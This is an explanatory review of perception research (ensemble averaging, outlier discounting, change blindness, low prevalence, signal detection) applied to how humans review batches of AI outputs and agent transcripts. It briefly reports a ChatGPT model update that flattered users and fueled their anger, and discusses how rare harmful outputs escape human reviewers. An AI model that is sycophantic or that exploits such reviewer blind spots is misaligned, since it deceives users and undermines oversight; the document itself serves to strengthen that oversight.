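# Ensemble perception and change blindness in the batch review of AI behavior

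## Batch review and the ways of scoring a reviewer

In batch review, one person judges many AI outputs in a single sitting, with the outputs shown together on a screen or in quick succession. An output can be a chatbot's reply, a code change, or a transcript, which is the log of what an AI agent wrote and did during a task. Developers use batch review to choose between models, and safety researchers use it to find behavior that test scores don't show. A harmful output is hard to spot when it appears only once in several hundred and looks much like the ordinary ones around it.

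In *ensemble perception*, a viewer rapidly extracts a group's summary properties, such as the average size of a set of circles. A viewer who attends to no particular item may perceive only these summaries. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the reasons people miss a specific target.

*Change blindness* is the failure to notice a visible difference between two successive views. In *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss*, even drivers with normal sight missed changes that happened at an intersection while they were looking the other way.

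People miss a larger share of targets when targets become rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more.

No known experiment tests ensemble perception on batches of AI output. Applying any of these effects to AI review is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on how well established the effect is and how closely the laboratory task resembles the reviewer's.

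### What the reviewer has on the screen

The simplest layout is a grid or list of replies. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, interviewed eight people who build or study systems based on language models. All eight inspected outputs by hand, typically tens to hundreds of them, in a chat window or spreadsheet. One startup founder printed a thousand replies, read them all and marked the ones that worked. Another put a few people in a conference room with a large stack. He cared most about the problematic outliers (replies that differ greatly from the rest in some respect), because users' trust depended on preventing them. Gero and colleagues worry that the variation that matters may be "hidden in plain sight" among so much similar text.

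A column of scores takes less time to review but shows less. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence staff had before the launch. Results generally looked good on the company's test sets and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their ratings and usage. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company launched the update anyway and began a full rollback four days after the rollout started. None of its pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy specifically, so staff could not have found a sycophancy score by reading the results more carefully.

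Reviewers also compare two model versions side by side. *LLM Comparator* (2024) presents a tool that displays a table in which each row holds a prompt, the replies of two models, a score from a third model acting as rater, and a summary of the rater's reasons. The tool colors the words that the two replies share. Comparison by eye can fail even with both versions in view. In the user study of *Lexara* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models that answer with charts, a participant said that two charts looked the same although their score indicated a difference. A viewer that marked differences in the charts' underlying specifications helped to explain such cases. *NeMo-Inspector* (2025) combines single samples, side-by-side comparison and aggregate statistics on one page.

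Programmers do a version of this when an AI agent edits their code and a diff tool marks the lines that changed. The marks make the changes hard to overlook, but the number of changes is a problem. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, some of whom felt they had to review all the code again after every fix because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. One said he read every line. Most of the developers never actively followed an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did mostly glanced at it.

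The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a batch of 6,390 agent transcripts, from nine models that each made ten attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks. Many of the transcripts were over 10,000 words long. At 10,000 words apiece, the batch would be about 64 million words, or roughly two years of full-time reading. The staff read a sample by hand and ran programs over the transcripts to measure what they had noticed. They could see from hand reading that one model kept refusing its tasks, but they needed a program to establish that it had failed to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. A fault that common will show up in almost any sample, but a sample could miss a fault that occurs in one transcript out of a thousand.

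Transcripts have since become longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a single run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent deployed sub-agents 79 times, and their work accounted for 89% of the tokens. The paper describes a "human attention bottleneck" in which the reviewer needs expert knowledge and has to connect events far apart in the log, while reviewing time cannot grow in step with the volume.

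People still read small collections in full. For *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer for a user, one researcher annotated all 200 runs against a list of codes and a second checked the annotations. Elsewhere, an automated screener picks which outputs a person will read. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, sends a run to a human if, for example, its automated judges disagree materially, a judge's confidence is too low, or the evidence fits more than one reading. The human gets the disputed part of the transcript, the state of the environment before and after, and the judges' verdicts.

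### Four ways past the reviewer

A harmful output can get through review because the reviewer is never shown it, does not look at it on the screen, looks at it but does not recognize it as harmful, or recognizes it but does not report it.

Perceptual psychology applies only to outputs that a person sees. Sampling and screening determine which outputs those are, and that is a question of arithmetic. If *BLINDSPOT*'s judges confidently agreed that a harmful run was harmless, the run could pass without a human opening it. The UK AI Security Institute's initial hand-read sample contained only failed attempts, so it could not have included an agent that misbehaved on the way to succeeding.

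For outputs that do reach the screen, the best-known breakdown of misses comes from radiology. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes how Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the misses, the clinician's eyes never landed on the nodule. In another 25%, they landed on it briefly and moved on. In the remaining 45%, the clinician looked at the nodule repeatedly or for a long time but did not report it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) explains that the line between brief and long was 600 milliseconds of looking within 2.8 degrees of the nodule.

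That cut-off is crude. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of errors in searches with several targets, points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others, so a single threshold may put some misses in the wrong class. A long look is also weak evidence of recognition, since the clinician may have considered the spot and judged it benign.

The division carries over to AI review, because a reviewer either looks at an output on the screen or doesn't, and the other categories apply in the same way. The percentages don't carry over, because a nodule sits in one place, while the harm in a transcript may lie in two steps hundreds of messages apart, neither alarming alone. A reviewer could read both steps carefully and still have nothing to recognize until they connected the two.

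Psychology has most to offer on outputs that the reviewer does not look at or does not recognize. It studies where people look, what they take in there, and the point at which they stop searching and answer that nothing is there, which researchers call the quitting threshold. It also gives a reason to distrust reviewers' own accounts of what they covered. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe recount, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then sometimes had to click on twelve places where they thought they had looked. Their memory of where they had looked was no better than their guesses about where someone else would have looked. The task is fairly similar to skimming a grid of replies, but less similar to reading a transcript line by line.

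Psychology explains only part of why problems go unreported. Nartker and colleagues found that people who denied having seen an unexpected object could still do better than chance when asked which side it had been on or what color it was. Some apparent blindness is therefore underconfidence, which instructions or incentives can change even where a better display might not. But an organization can also disregard a warning, even when reviewers notice a problem and report it. OpenAI's testers said that something felt off, and the company decided to launch anyway.

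### Hits, false alarms and the two numbers behind them

Scoring a reviewer starts with *prevalence*, the share of reviewed outputs that are targets, which here means harmful outputs. A *hit* is a target that the reviewer flags, a *miss* is a target that the reviewer doesn't flag, and a *false alarm* is a harmless output that the reviewer flags. The *hit rate* is the share of harmful outputs that the reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless outputs that the reviewer flags.

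Neither rate means much alone, since anyone can reach a perfect hit rate by flagging everything. Signal detection theory uses both rates to separate *sensitivity*, how well the reviewer can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, from *criterion*, how much evidence the reviewer needs before calling an output harmful. In its standard form, the theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of harm. The amounts from harmless outputs form a bell curve, and those from harmful outputs form another of the same width, further up the scale. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The reviewer flags any output whose evidence exceeds a cut-off, and the criterion, written c, is the distance of that cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means the reviewer leans toward judging outputs harmless.

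d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Suppose a reviewer goes through 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are harmful (a prevalence of 1%). The reviewer catches 7 of the 10 and also flags 20 of the 990 harmless ones. The hit rate is 0.70 (z = 0.52) and the false-alarm rate is 0.020 (z = −2.05). This gives a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of about 0.76, which means the reviewer discriminates well and is rather reluctant to flag. Of the 27 flags, 7 (26%) are correct.

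Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here, because this reviewer judges 97.7% of the outputs correctly, while one who flagged nothing would score 99%.

Holding sensitivity fixed and moving only the criterion changes the outcome a good deal:

| Criterion (c) | Harmful outputs caught, of 10 | Harmless outputs flagged, of 990 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 98 | 8% |
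| 0.76 | 7 | 20 | 26% |
| 1.29 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

The reviewer in the bottom row misses half of the harmful outputs but can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones exactly as well as the reviewer in the top row. Caruso and colleagues describe the low-prevalence effect as mainly a move down such a table: as targets become rarer, people demand more evidence, miss more targets, and usually raise fewer false alarms.

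Prevalence also affects how likely a flag is to be correct, even if the reviewer's behavior stays the same. If 500 of the 1,000 outputs were harmful, the hit and false-alarm rates in the worked example would give 350 hits and 10 false alarms, so 97% of the flags would be correct. Laboratory studies typically use a baseline prevalence of 50%, but Caruso and colleagues note that prevalence is well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

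Neither d′ nor c shows why a harmful output was missed. A reviewer who skipped 300 of the 1,000 outputs at random, and recognized every harmful one among the rest, would on average also catch 7 of the 10. With the same 20 false alarms, that reviewer would get the same d′ and c as one who read everything and misjudged three harmful outputs. The calculation also leaves out any outputs that a screener removed beforehand. When there are few targets, the estimate of d′ is imprecise. In the example, one more catch would raise it from 2.6 to 2.9. Calculating a hit rate also requires knowing which outputs were harmful, and in ordinary review nobody knows this. One way around that is to add planted cases, which are known targets, to the review stream and count how many the reviewer reports.

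## Experiments on judging a group of items by its average

People can look at a group of items, judge its average accurately, and still be unable to say which items were in it. *Seeing Sets* (Ariely, 2001) showed this with circular spots. Two students saw a set of 4 to 16 spots in four sizes for half a second, then a single test spot, and judged whether it was larger or smaller than the set's average. When the four sizes were close together, the students could detect a difference of about 4–6%. When each size was 40% larger than the one below it, they needed a difference of about 6–12%. They did as well or slightly better with large sets compared with small ones.

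The students knew far less about the individual spots. In a second task, they had to say whether the test spot had been in the set. Within the set's range of sizes, they did not distinguish spots that had been in the set from spots that hadn't, even though the two differed by at least 18%, about three times the difference they could detect in a set of identical spots. Sets of four were no easier than sets of 16. When Ariely showed two test spots and had the students pick the one from the set, they scored barely above chance. They knew roughly where the range ended, though, and tended to reject spots outside it.

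Canceled errors explain part, but not all, of why the students judged the average better than individual spots. Someone who misjudges every spot a little will still get the average about right, because the errors partly cancel. Ariely simulated an observer of this kind. The simulated observer had to misjudge each spot by 12% to match the students' results for the average, but by 40% to match their results for individual spots.

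Two students is a very small sample, but later work with more people had similar results. In *Global and local interference effects in ensemble encoding*, Sama, Srikanthan and colleagues (2021) showed participants eight triangles for 400 milliseconds, pointing in directions at least 20° apart. Participants could not distinguish the directions they had seen from unseen directions within the set's range. Sama and colleagues conclude that people probably infer an item's value from the average and the range. A reviewer who glanced at a grid of replies and later felt sure they had seen a particular kind of reply could be making the same mistake. This inference is weak for text, because half a second is too short to read a paragraph. It is stronger for properties that are visible at a glance, such as a reply's length.

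Rare items also have little effect on an average arithmetically. If one spot in a set of 16 is 40% larger than the others, the average diameter rises by 2.5%, which is less than Ariely's students could detect even in the easiest sets. In a batch of 500 replies, one extreme reply moves the average by one five-hundredth of its distance from the rest. Even a reviewer who perceived the average perfectly would learn almost nothing from it about a single harmful reply.

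### From spots to faces and value

Researchers have since found that people can also average properties much closer to what a reviewer judges. Whitney and Yamanashi Leib (2018), in *Ensemble Perception*, review experiments in which people judged the average emotion, gender or family resemblance of a crowd of faces, sometimes after a glance of perhaps 100 milliseconds. People did worse when the faces were upside down or scrambled. This suggests that they were averaging the expressions themselves rather than patches of light and dark, which are still there when a face is turned upside down.

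In another experiment in the review, people rated how lifelike a mixed group of animals, insects, plants and household objects was on average. Their ratings closely tracked the average of the ratings other people had given the items individually. This was true when the group was shown for 250 milliseconds, even if viewers could not recall the individual items. Whitney and Yamanashi Leib also include attractiveness among the qualities people can average, and Iakovlev and Utochkin (2023), in *Ensemble averaging*, include economic value. Other researchers have tested how people average written numbers and charts.

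Viewers also perceive how varied a group is. After seeing up to 16 faces for one second, people could match and compare how varied the expressions were. Whitney and Yamanashi Leib suggest that this might help people identify outliers. But viewers can sense that a crowd is mixed without knowing which face is the odd one, and people who judge a crowd's average emotion well can fail to notice when individual faces change.

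Lifelikeness is perhaps the closest of these properties to a judgment such as "these replies are mostly friendly", since it depends on what the items are as well as how they look. But the items were pictures, so the result gives at most moderate support for a similar claim about the tone of several paragraphs if the reviewer has read them all, and weak support if the reviewer has only skimmed them.

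### How an outlier loses weight

When people judge a group's average, an item that differs greatly from the rest often counts for less than its share. Haberman and Whitney (2010) showed people 12 faces on a continuum from happy to sad. Ten had fairly similar expressions, and two were far from the others. Participants then adjusted a test face until it matched the group's average expression, and their settings indicated that they had given the two deviant faces less weight. The deviant faces didn't draw attention at once, and participants could neither locate nor identify them.

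Epstein, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues repeated the experiment with tilted lines in *The Outlier Paradox* (2020). Their 26 observers saw 12 lines for 200 milliseconds and then turned a test line to match the average tilt of the whole group. On half of the trials, two of the lines were tilted about 72° away from the average of the other ten, which shifted the average of all 12 by about 12°. The observers' settings were closer to the average of the ten similar lines than to the average of all 12, although they had been told to include every line. Their settings were still less accurate than on trials without outliers.

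Epstein and colleagues tested whether any widely spread set is hard to average by giving 16 new participants a third kind of set, with lines spread evenly across the same total range as the set with two outliers. People were faster and more accurate with the two outliers than with the even spread, and fastest and most accurate when there were neither outliers nor a wide range. This pattern fits the idea that people partly remove the outliers and then average a narrower set.

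A viewer would seem to need the average before knowing which items to leave out of it. Epstein and colleagues propose that the viewer estimates the average repeatedly. The first estimate weights every line about equally, so the odd lines pull it toward themselves. Lines far from that estimate then lose weight, so the next estimate falls closer to the majority. The odd lines are now even farther from the estimate and lose more weight.

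If that is right, outliers should have the most influence at the start. A third experiment, with another 26 people, tested this by covering the lines with a jumble of other lines after 50, 100, 200, 300 or 500 milliseconds. Settings leaned toward the outliers at every duration up to 300 milliseconds, but the lean shrank as the duration increased and was not measurable at 500 milliseconds.

Iakovlev and Utochkin's model avoids the circularity. Each line excites nerve cells tuned to its tilt and, more weakly, cells tuned to similar tilts. A later layer of cells adds up these responses, and the viewer takes the peak of the total as the average. Similar lines produce overlapping responses that add up to a high peak. A line 72° away adds a small separate bump and hardly moves that peak, so nothing has to identify it as an outlier first. The model has no term for viewing time, so it doesn't by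 itself explain why the outliers' influence shrinks over half a second.

Researchers call the general pattern *robust averaging*. It can be written as a weighted mean:

estimate = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here x₁ is the value of the first item, w₁ is its weight, and n is the number of items. An ordinary average gives every item the same weight, while robust averaging gives less weight to items far from the middle.

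Gibbs, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Robust averaging of emotional faces and its association with psychotic-like experiences*, analyzed the choices of 206 people who saw eight faces for two seconds and judged whether the group was on average more positive or more negative. The researchers ranked the faces in each display from angriest to happiest and estimated each rank's weight, meaning how strongly it affected the choices. The mean weight was 0.44 for the four middle faces and 0.20 for the four outer faces (two at each end).

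As an illustration, take eight faces with values of 2, 6, 34, 36, 38, 40, 41 and 43 on a scale from 1 (angry) to 50 (happy):

| Method | Weight of each middle face | Weight of each outer face | Resulting average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | 1 | 30.0 |
| Robust averaging | 0.44 | 0.20 | 32.6 |
| Outer faces ignored | 1 | 0 | 37.0 |

Robust averaging makes the group seem somewhat happier than it is, but the two angry faces still have a clear effect. Gibbs and colleagues found the difference in weights only when the expressions varied widely. In more uniform groups, the middle and outer faces counted about equally.

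This suggests that a reviewer's overall impression of a batch may not fully reflect a few deviant outputs. The inference is moderately strong for a quick look at a display of faces or shapes, but weak for a transcript that someone reads over several minutes, because the time course that Epstein and colleagues measured is shorter than the time it takes to read one line.

### Whether a discounted item goes unnoticed

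Epstein and colleagues never told their participants about the outliers or asked anyone to find them, so their results show how much the odd lines affected the average but not whether people noticed them. A person can see an outlier and still leave it out of the average, just as a judge who throws out the highest and lowest scores in a diving competition has seen both.

Haberman and Whitney's experiment bears on noticing because participants could not locate the deviant faces. But faces may be a special case. Epstein and colleagues point out that several earlier studies found faces resistant to pop-out, although other researchers disagree, and that a face is more complex to pick out than a tilted line.

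An outlier can stand out in a set of lines. In an experiment by Hochstein and colleagues (2018), which Epstein and colleagues describe, people either compared the average tilt of two sets of lines or looked for an outlier in one of them. How well they found the outlier depended mostly on its distance from the edge of the set's range. Comparing averages was faster and did not depend on the range. Hochstein and colleagues propose that people detect the outlier because it produces a separate peak in the pooled response of the nerve cells. On this view, the same separation keeps an outlier from moving the average and makes it possible to find. The participants knew they were looking for outliers, which may have helped.

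Distance from the edge of the range matters because the ordinary items also affect how easily a target stands out. Ariely had similarly suggested that the more varied the surrounding items are, the more a target must differ from their average to stand out. A harmful reply should therefore be easier to spot among nearly identical replies than in a varied batch, if the difference is visible at a glance. This inference is moderately strong for differences in length, layout or color, but it fails for differences that only reading reveals, as when two refusals may differ by the single word "not".

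An accidental mark in the images can change the result of an experiment on finding one emotional face in a crowd. Hansen and Hansen reported that people detected angry faces faster than happy ones. Luo, Bartlett and Nicholls (2025) recount in *Stay calm in crowds* that Hansen and Hansen's conversion of the photographs had left a black blotch at the base of each angry face. After Purcell and colleagues removed the blotch, people detected happy faces faster. Later studies have found advantages for both emotions, depending partly on whether the faces were photographs or drawings. A test of whether reviewers notice harmful outputs could go wrong in the same way if the planted cases had unusual formatting or length.

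Extra items also affect averaging and searching differently. In *Capacity and architecture of emotional face-ensemble coding*, Fitousi (2025) showed people one or four faces. In the averaging task, they judged whether the expression was on average stronger or weaker than that of a standard face. They were slower and made more errors with four faces. But they were still faster than predicted by a model in which the four faces are processed at the same time, independently, each as fast as it would be alone, which means that seeing the faces together helped people process them.

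In the search task, people decided whether a display showed happiness or anger. Every face in a display had the same expression, so finding one was enough. Extra faces still worsened performance. In one version, people were 28 milliseconds slower with four copies of a face than with one, and they did worse than the corresponding model. How well people judge averages is therefore a poor guide to how well they find a particular item. This is a reason for caution in batch review, because a reviewer who correctly describes a model's general behavior has not shown that they would have caught a rare failure. The inference is moderately strong, since it implies only that the two skills should be tested separately.

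### When strong items gain weight

Extreme items sometimes have a disproportionate influence on the perceived average. Goldenberg and colleagues, whose work Luo and colleagues review, showed people up to 12 faces with expressions ranging from neutral to extremely angry or extremely happy. People judged the average emotion to be stronger than it was, an effect called *amplification*. Goldenberg and colleagues attribute this to viewers looking at strong expressions first, which gives those faces more weight in the overall impression. Longer viewing increased the effect for angry faces, whereas it reduced the influence of the tilted outliers in Epstein and colleagues' experiment.

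Luo and colleagues tested whether amplification also affects counting. In four online experiments, 584 people saw 30 faces of two kinds and, in most of the experiments, decided whether there were equal numbers of each. They slightly undercounted the emotional faces. If emotional faces dominated the impression, people should have overcounted them and called the two groups equal when fewer than 15 of the faces were emotional. With photographs shown for five seconds, the numbers seemed equal when there were on average 15.14 angry faces, or 15.12 happy ones. With drawn faces, they seemed equal at 15.32 angry faces after two seconds and 15.21 after five.

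When the other faces were happy instead of neutral, people slightly overcounted the angry faces in photographs, and the balance point fell to 14.88. Drawings produced no reliable bias. All of these shifts are less than half a face out of 30, so they would hardly affect anyone's estimate of how common a behavior is. But they do show that amplification depends on the question and on the contrast within the group. Luo and colleagues suggest that people deliberately suppress attention to emotional faces to stay calm, but the evidence is indirect because participants only pressed keys to report their judgments.

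An item's value to the viewer can also increase its influence on the estimated average. In *Value associations bias ensemble perception*, Dodgson and Raymond (2019) first taught people that circles of one color could earn them large rewards. The participants then estimated the average size of 12 circles in three colors, without rewards. Their estimates were biased toward the size of the circles in the valuable color. The bias disappeared when the display was shown for 200 milliseconds and then immediately covered by a colored pattern, so it seems to arise late, after the viewer has formed a first impression. In an earlier experiment by De Fockert and Marchant, asking people to attend to the most extreme circle in a group also increased that circle's influence on the estimated average.

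Sama and colleagues distinguish between items that look foreign to the group, which a viewer may discount, and items that belong to the group but stand out, which can pull the perceived average toward themselves. In batch review, a few lurid replies might therefore make a model seem worse than it is, while a calmly worded harmful reply might not change the reviewer's impression. This inference is weak because the participants in these experiments weren't reading, and a reviewer looking for harm has different priorities from someone asked for an average.

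### Whole sets or a few items

Researchers disagree about how people arrive at an average. Myczek and Simons (2008) argued that viewers may select a few items and average only those. If so, accurate averages would not show that viewers had taken in the whole set.

Dodgson and Raymond list the main arguments against the idea that people estimate an average from only a few items. People judge averages about as accurately for large sets as for small ones, and sometimes more accurately, even though a few items make up a smaller share of a large set. They can also judge the average of a display shown for 50 milliseconds, or for 200 if a pattern immediately covers it, which is too short for attention to move from one item to another. People can also report the average emotion of faces, or the average of written numbers, when they cannot identify the individual items.

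None of this rules out sampling. Iakovlev and Utochkin note that, in many mathematical models, a small share of the items is enough to match people's accuracy. The effective sample is the number of items that an otherwise ideal observer would need to do equally well. In these models it grows roughly with the square root of the size of the set, so it would be about four for a set of 16 and ten for a set of 100. A real viewer may use more items but use them less efficiently.

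Lopsided sets offer a sharper test of whether people take a random sample and calculate an ordinary average. If they did, their errors would fall on both sides of the true average and cancel out over many trials. Iakovlev and Utochkin showed people 24 triangles, most of them pointing in similar directions, with the rest spread out to one side. The estimates were consistently too close to the most common direction, which counts against random sampling with equal weights. The larger dispute remains open because two models predicted the results accurately. One is the model with pooled nerve responses. In the other, people sample items at random and then give less weight to the extreme ones.

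Whether people sample a few items or take in the whole set, a general impression is unlikely to reveal a rare output. If they sample ten items at random from 100, they would include a single outlier only one time in ten. If they take in the whole set, the outlier contributes a hundredth of an ordinary average, or less under robust averaging. The difference matters more for designing a display. Sampling would leave some outputs unexamined, so a layout that directed attention to different places could help. If people process the whole set, information about the outlier may reach them but become indistinguishable in the average.

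### Ratings that drift toward the neighbors

The average can also affect how people judge an item they are looking at directly. Alwis and Haberman (2020), in *Emotional judgments of scenes are influenced by unintentional averaging*, had 50 students rate 190 pictures, one at a time, from −5 (negative) to +5 (positive). The students then saw the pictures again in groups of four, either all positive or all negative by their own earlier ratings. After a second, a green border marked one picture. Half a second later the pictures disappeared and the student rated the marked one again, a task to which the other three were irrelevant.

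The new rating tended to move toward the average of the three neighbors. Some of this movement would happen by chance, because a picture first rated +5 can only go down. Alwis and Haberman therefore looked at pictures that the student had first rated +3 or −3. The ratings of these pictures moved toward the neighbors' average on 73% of trials, compared with 45% expected from random answers. The shifts matched the average of all three neighbors better than the rating of one neighbor picked at random. The effect remained in a second experiment, with 19 students, when the neighbors were turned upside down.

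The drift was small. When a rating moved toward the neighbors, it moved about 16% of the way. The average drift over all trials must have been smaller, because that figure leaves out the trials where the rating moved away or didn't change. Memory may also have contributed, since the picture was gone by the time the student rated it.

Suppose the 16% applied to AI outputs. A reply that a reviewer would rate 8 out of 10 for harmfulness on its own would get about 7 when its neighbors averaged 2. If every rating shifted toward the neighbors' average by the same proportion, the harmful reply would still rank highest in its batch. A reviewer who picked out the worst reply in each batch would still find it, but one who flagged only replies rated 7.5 or higher would miss it. The same reply could also get a higher rating in a batch of more harmful replies, which would distort comparisons between models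 if reviewers saw each model's outputs in a separate grid.

This inference is moderately strong for screenshots or generated images, which resemble the pictures in the experiment, and weak for text. The example also goes beyond the data, since its gap between an item and its neighbors is 6 points, while the gap in the experiment averaged only 0.61. Showing outputs one at a time would remove the neighbors from the screen, but Alwis and Haberman did not test whether items seen just beforehand have a similar effect.

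## Experiments on changes that people fail to notice

A reviewer comparing two versions of a model has to notice what changed between them as well as judge their outputs. People often miss large, simple changes if something interrupts their view at the moment of the change.

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, introduced the *flicker method* for studying changes that people fail to notice. A photograph and an altered copy alternate on a screen, with a brief blank between them, until the viewer presses a key and describes the change. In the first experiment, each picture stayed up for 240 milliseconds and each blank for 80. One object changed color, moved, or appeared and disappeared. The ten participants knew what kinds of change to expect.

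Rensink and colleagues had also asked five other people to describe each scene. When the changing object was one that at least three of the five had mentioned, participants took 4.7 seconds on average to find the change. When nobody had mentioned it, they took 10.9 seconds, and some people needed more than 50 seconds for a few pictures. Without the blanks, people found either kind of change in about 0.9 seconds.

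When one object suddenly changes in a still picture, it produces a motion signal only at that spot, which draws the viewer's attention. The blank makes the whole picture vanish and return, so every part of the screen produces a signal at once and masks the one from the changed object. The viewer then has to check the picture item by item against memory.

Rensink and colleagues also tested two other explanations. If people had lacked time to memorize the pictures, longer viewing should have helped, but showing each version for 560 milliseconds made little difference. If the flicker had made objects hard to see, naming the changing object in advance should not have helped much, but it made people far faster. O'Regan and colleagues later flashed a few shapes on the picture, like mud on a windshield, without covering the change, and people still missed many changes.

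A reviewer who flips between two browser tabs or scrolls from one chart to another also loses the motion signal. The experiments are moderately strong evidence about this kind of review for charts and screenshots. Losing the motion signal matters less for text, because a new model version usually rewords every reply, so the signal would come from everywhere anyway. Placing the versions side by side gives the reviewer less to remember, but the reviewer still has to compare them item by item.

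### One look at each version

In the *one-shot method*, people see each version only once before they answer. This is closer to how a reviewer works, reading the old reply, then the new one, and moving on. Simons (2000) points out in *Current Approaches to Change Blindness* that researchers can calculate sensitivity and criterion if they include pairs with no change.

Duncan and Van der Stigchel (2019), in *Constancy bias*, had 16 people look at four shapes for 150 milliseconds, wait two seconds, and then say whether a second display of four shapes was different. People were right on 81% of the trials without a change and 66% of the trials with one. Those averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3 and a response bias (c) of about 0.23 toward answering "unchanged".

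The bias disappeared when the colored background changed just before the second display. Duncan and Van der Stigchel conclude that when people have no memory of an item, they use its surroundings to guess whether it has changed. A reviewer might therefore be more likely to call two sets of replies the same if both have the same familiar layout, though this is a weak inference because the experiment used shapes that people saw for a fraction of a second.

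### What happens to the first view

Researchers disagree about why people miss these changes. The viewer may never have stored the first view, may have stored it only until the second view overwrote it, or may have kept it but not compared it with the second.

In the strongest version of the idea that people store nothing, they keep no visual details because they can always look again. Simons finds a weaker version more plausible, in which people keep only what they need for the next glance, such as where objects are. Duncan and Van der Stigchel's results are consistent with the weaker version. Their participants noticed about 92% of changes in which a shape moved, but only about 48% of those in which a new shape replaced an old one.

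Rensink and colleagues favor the explanation that the second picture overwrites whatever the viewer isn't attending to in the first. The blank between their pictures lasted 80 milliseconds, while the brief visual trace an image leaves lasts about 300. If the trace had survived the second picture's arrival, people could have spotted a moved object by seeing it in two places at once.

An outdoor experiment by Simons and colleagues is hard to explain by overwriting. An experimenter holding a basketball asked pedestrians for directions, and a passing group of students quietly took the ball. Only three pedestrians mentioned this when the experimenter asked whether anything had changed. When the experimenter asked specifically about a basketball, more than half remembered it, and some could describe its unusual colors. They had a memory of the ball and could see the experimenter without it, but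 hadn't compared the two. The results were preliminary. A leading question can produce some false memories, but it would not supply the right colors.

These accounts may each be right for different tasks. Simons suggests that overwriting explains change blindness better in simple displays than in meaningful scenes. In *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes*, Wright, Pellaers and deKergommeaux (2024) conclude from flicker experiments with colored lines that poor memory and failed comparison can both cause change blindness.

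The difference affects what would help a reviewer. Someone who remembers the old reply but hasn't compared it with the new one might benefit from a specific question, such as "Did the old version mention the maximum dose?" Someone who has forgotten the old reply, or never took it in, needs to see it again. Reopening the old reply would help in every case, so the argument for keeping it easily accessible is fairly strong.

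### Noticing a shift in the whole group

A reviewer might miss every individual change and still sense that the batch had shifted. Haberman and Whitney (2011), in *Efficient summary statistical representation when change localization fails*, tested this with ten people and two sets of 16 faces. Each set appeared for one second, with half a second between them. In the second set, the four saddest faces had become the four happiest, or the reverse, and the other 12 stayed the same. Participants said which set was happier on average and then tried to pick any one place where a face had changed.

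| Task | Correct | Expected without any sense of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Locate one of the four changed faces | 51.5% | 25% (pure guessing) |
| Choose the happier set, all trials | 72.4% | 67.7% |
| Choose the happier set, trials where location failed | 62.8% | 50% |

The location score of 51.5% is about what people would get by checking two or three of the 16 faces. Anyone who found a changed face could also work out which set was happier, so the score expected from located changes and guessing alone is above 50%. If x is the share of trials on which people actually located a change, and they guessed on the rest, then x + 0.25(1 − x) = 0.515, so x is about 0.353. They would choose the happier set on all of those trials and on half of the others, which gives 0.353 + 0.647 × 0.5, or about 67.7%.

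The key result, in the last row of the table, is that people still chose the happier set more often than chance when they picked the wrong place. Haberman and Whitney conclude that people can perceive a change in the average without being able to locate the items that caused it. Doing two tasks at once did not explain the poor location scores, since five participants did no better when location was their only task. Three people who saw only one of the two sets could not reliably tell which was happier, although three is too few to rule out a small effect. Haberman and Whitney also note that failing to locate a change isn't the same as failing to detect it.

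In *Can change detection succeed when change localization fails?*, Oriet, Giesinger and Stewart (2020) ran four experiments with faces and with objects of different sizes. They found little evidence that people can reliably detect a change in the average when they cannot locate any of the individual changes. They argue that people watch a few items and infer from them the direction in which the whole set has changed. For example, a participant might notice a face becoming happier but then pick the wrong location for it. They also suggest that the location task interferes with averaging, because locating a change requires attention to single items, while averaging requires attention to the whole set.

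A reviewer who looks through replies from a new model version may feel that it "seems the same". If Haberman and Whitney are right, this feeling is weak evidence that the average hasn't moved much, because participants who failed to locate a change were right about the average only 63% of the time, even though a quarter of the faces had gone from one extreme to the other. If Oriet and colleagues are right, the feeling is evidence only about the few replies that the reviewer happened to compare.

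On either account, the feeling gives little information about a rare change, just as a general impression gives little information about a single outlier. One changed face would have moved the average only a quarter as far as the four did. Someone who compared three of the 16 faces would have had a 61% chance of including at least one of the four that changed, but only a 19% chance of including the changed face if there had been just one.

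A group's summary can also stay the same while every item in the group changes. *Perception of ensemble statistics requires attention* (Jackson-Nielsen, Cohen and Pitts, 2017) describes an experiment by Ward and colleagues in which people judged how varied the colors in a group of letters were. The participants did better than chance even when they didn't notice that every letter had changed color partway through.

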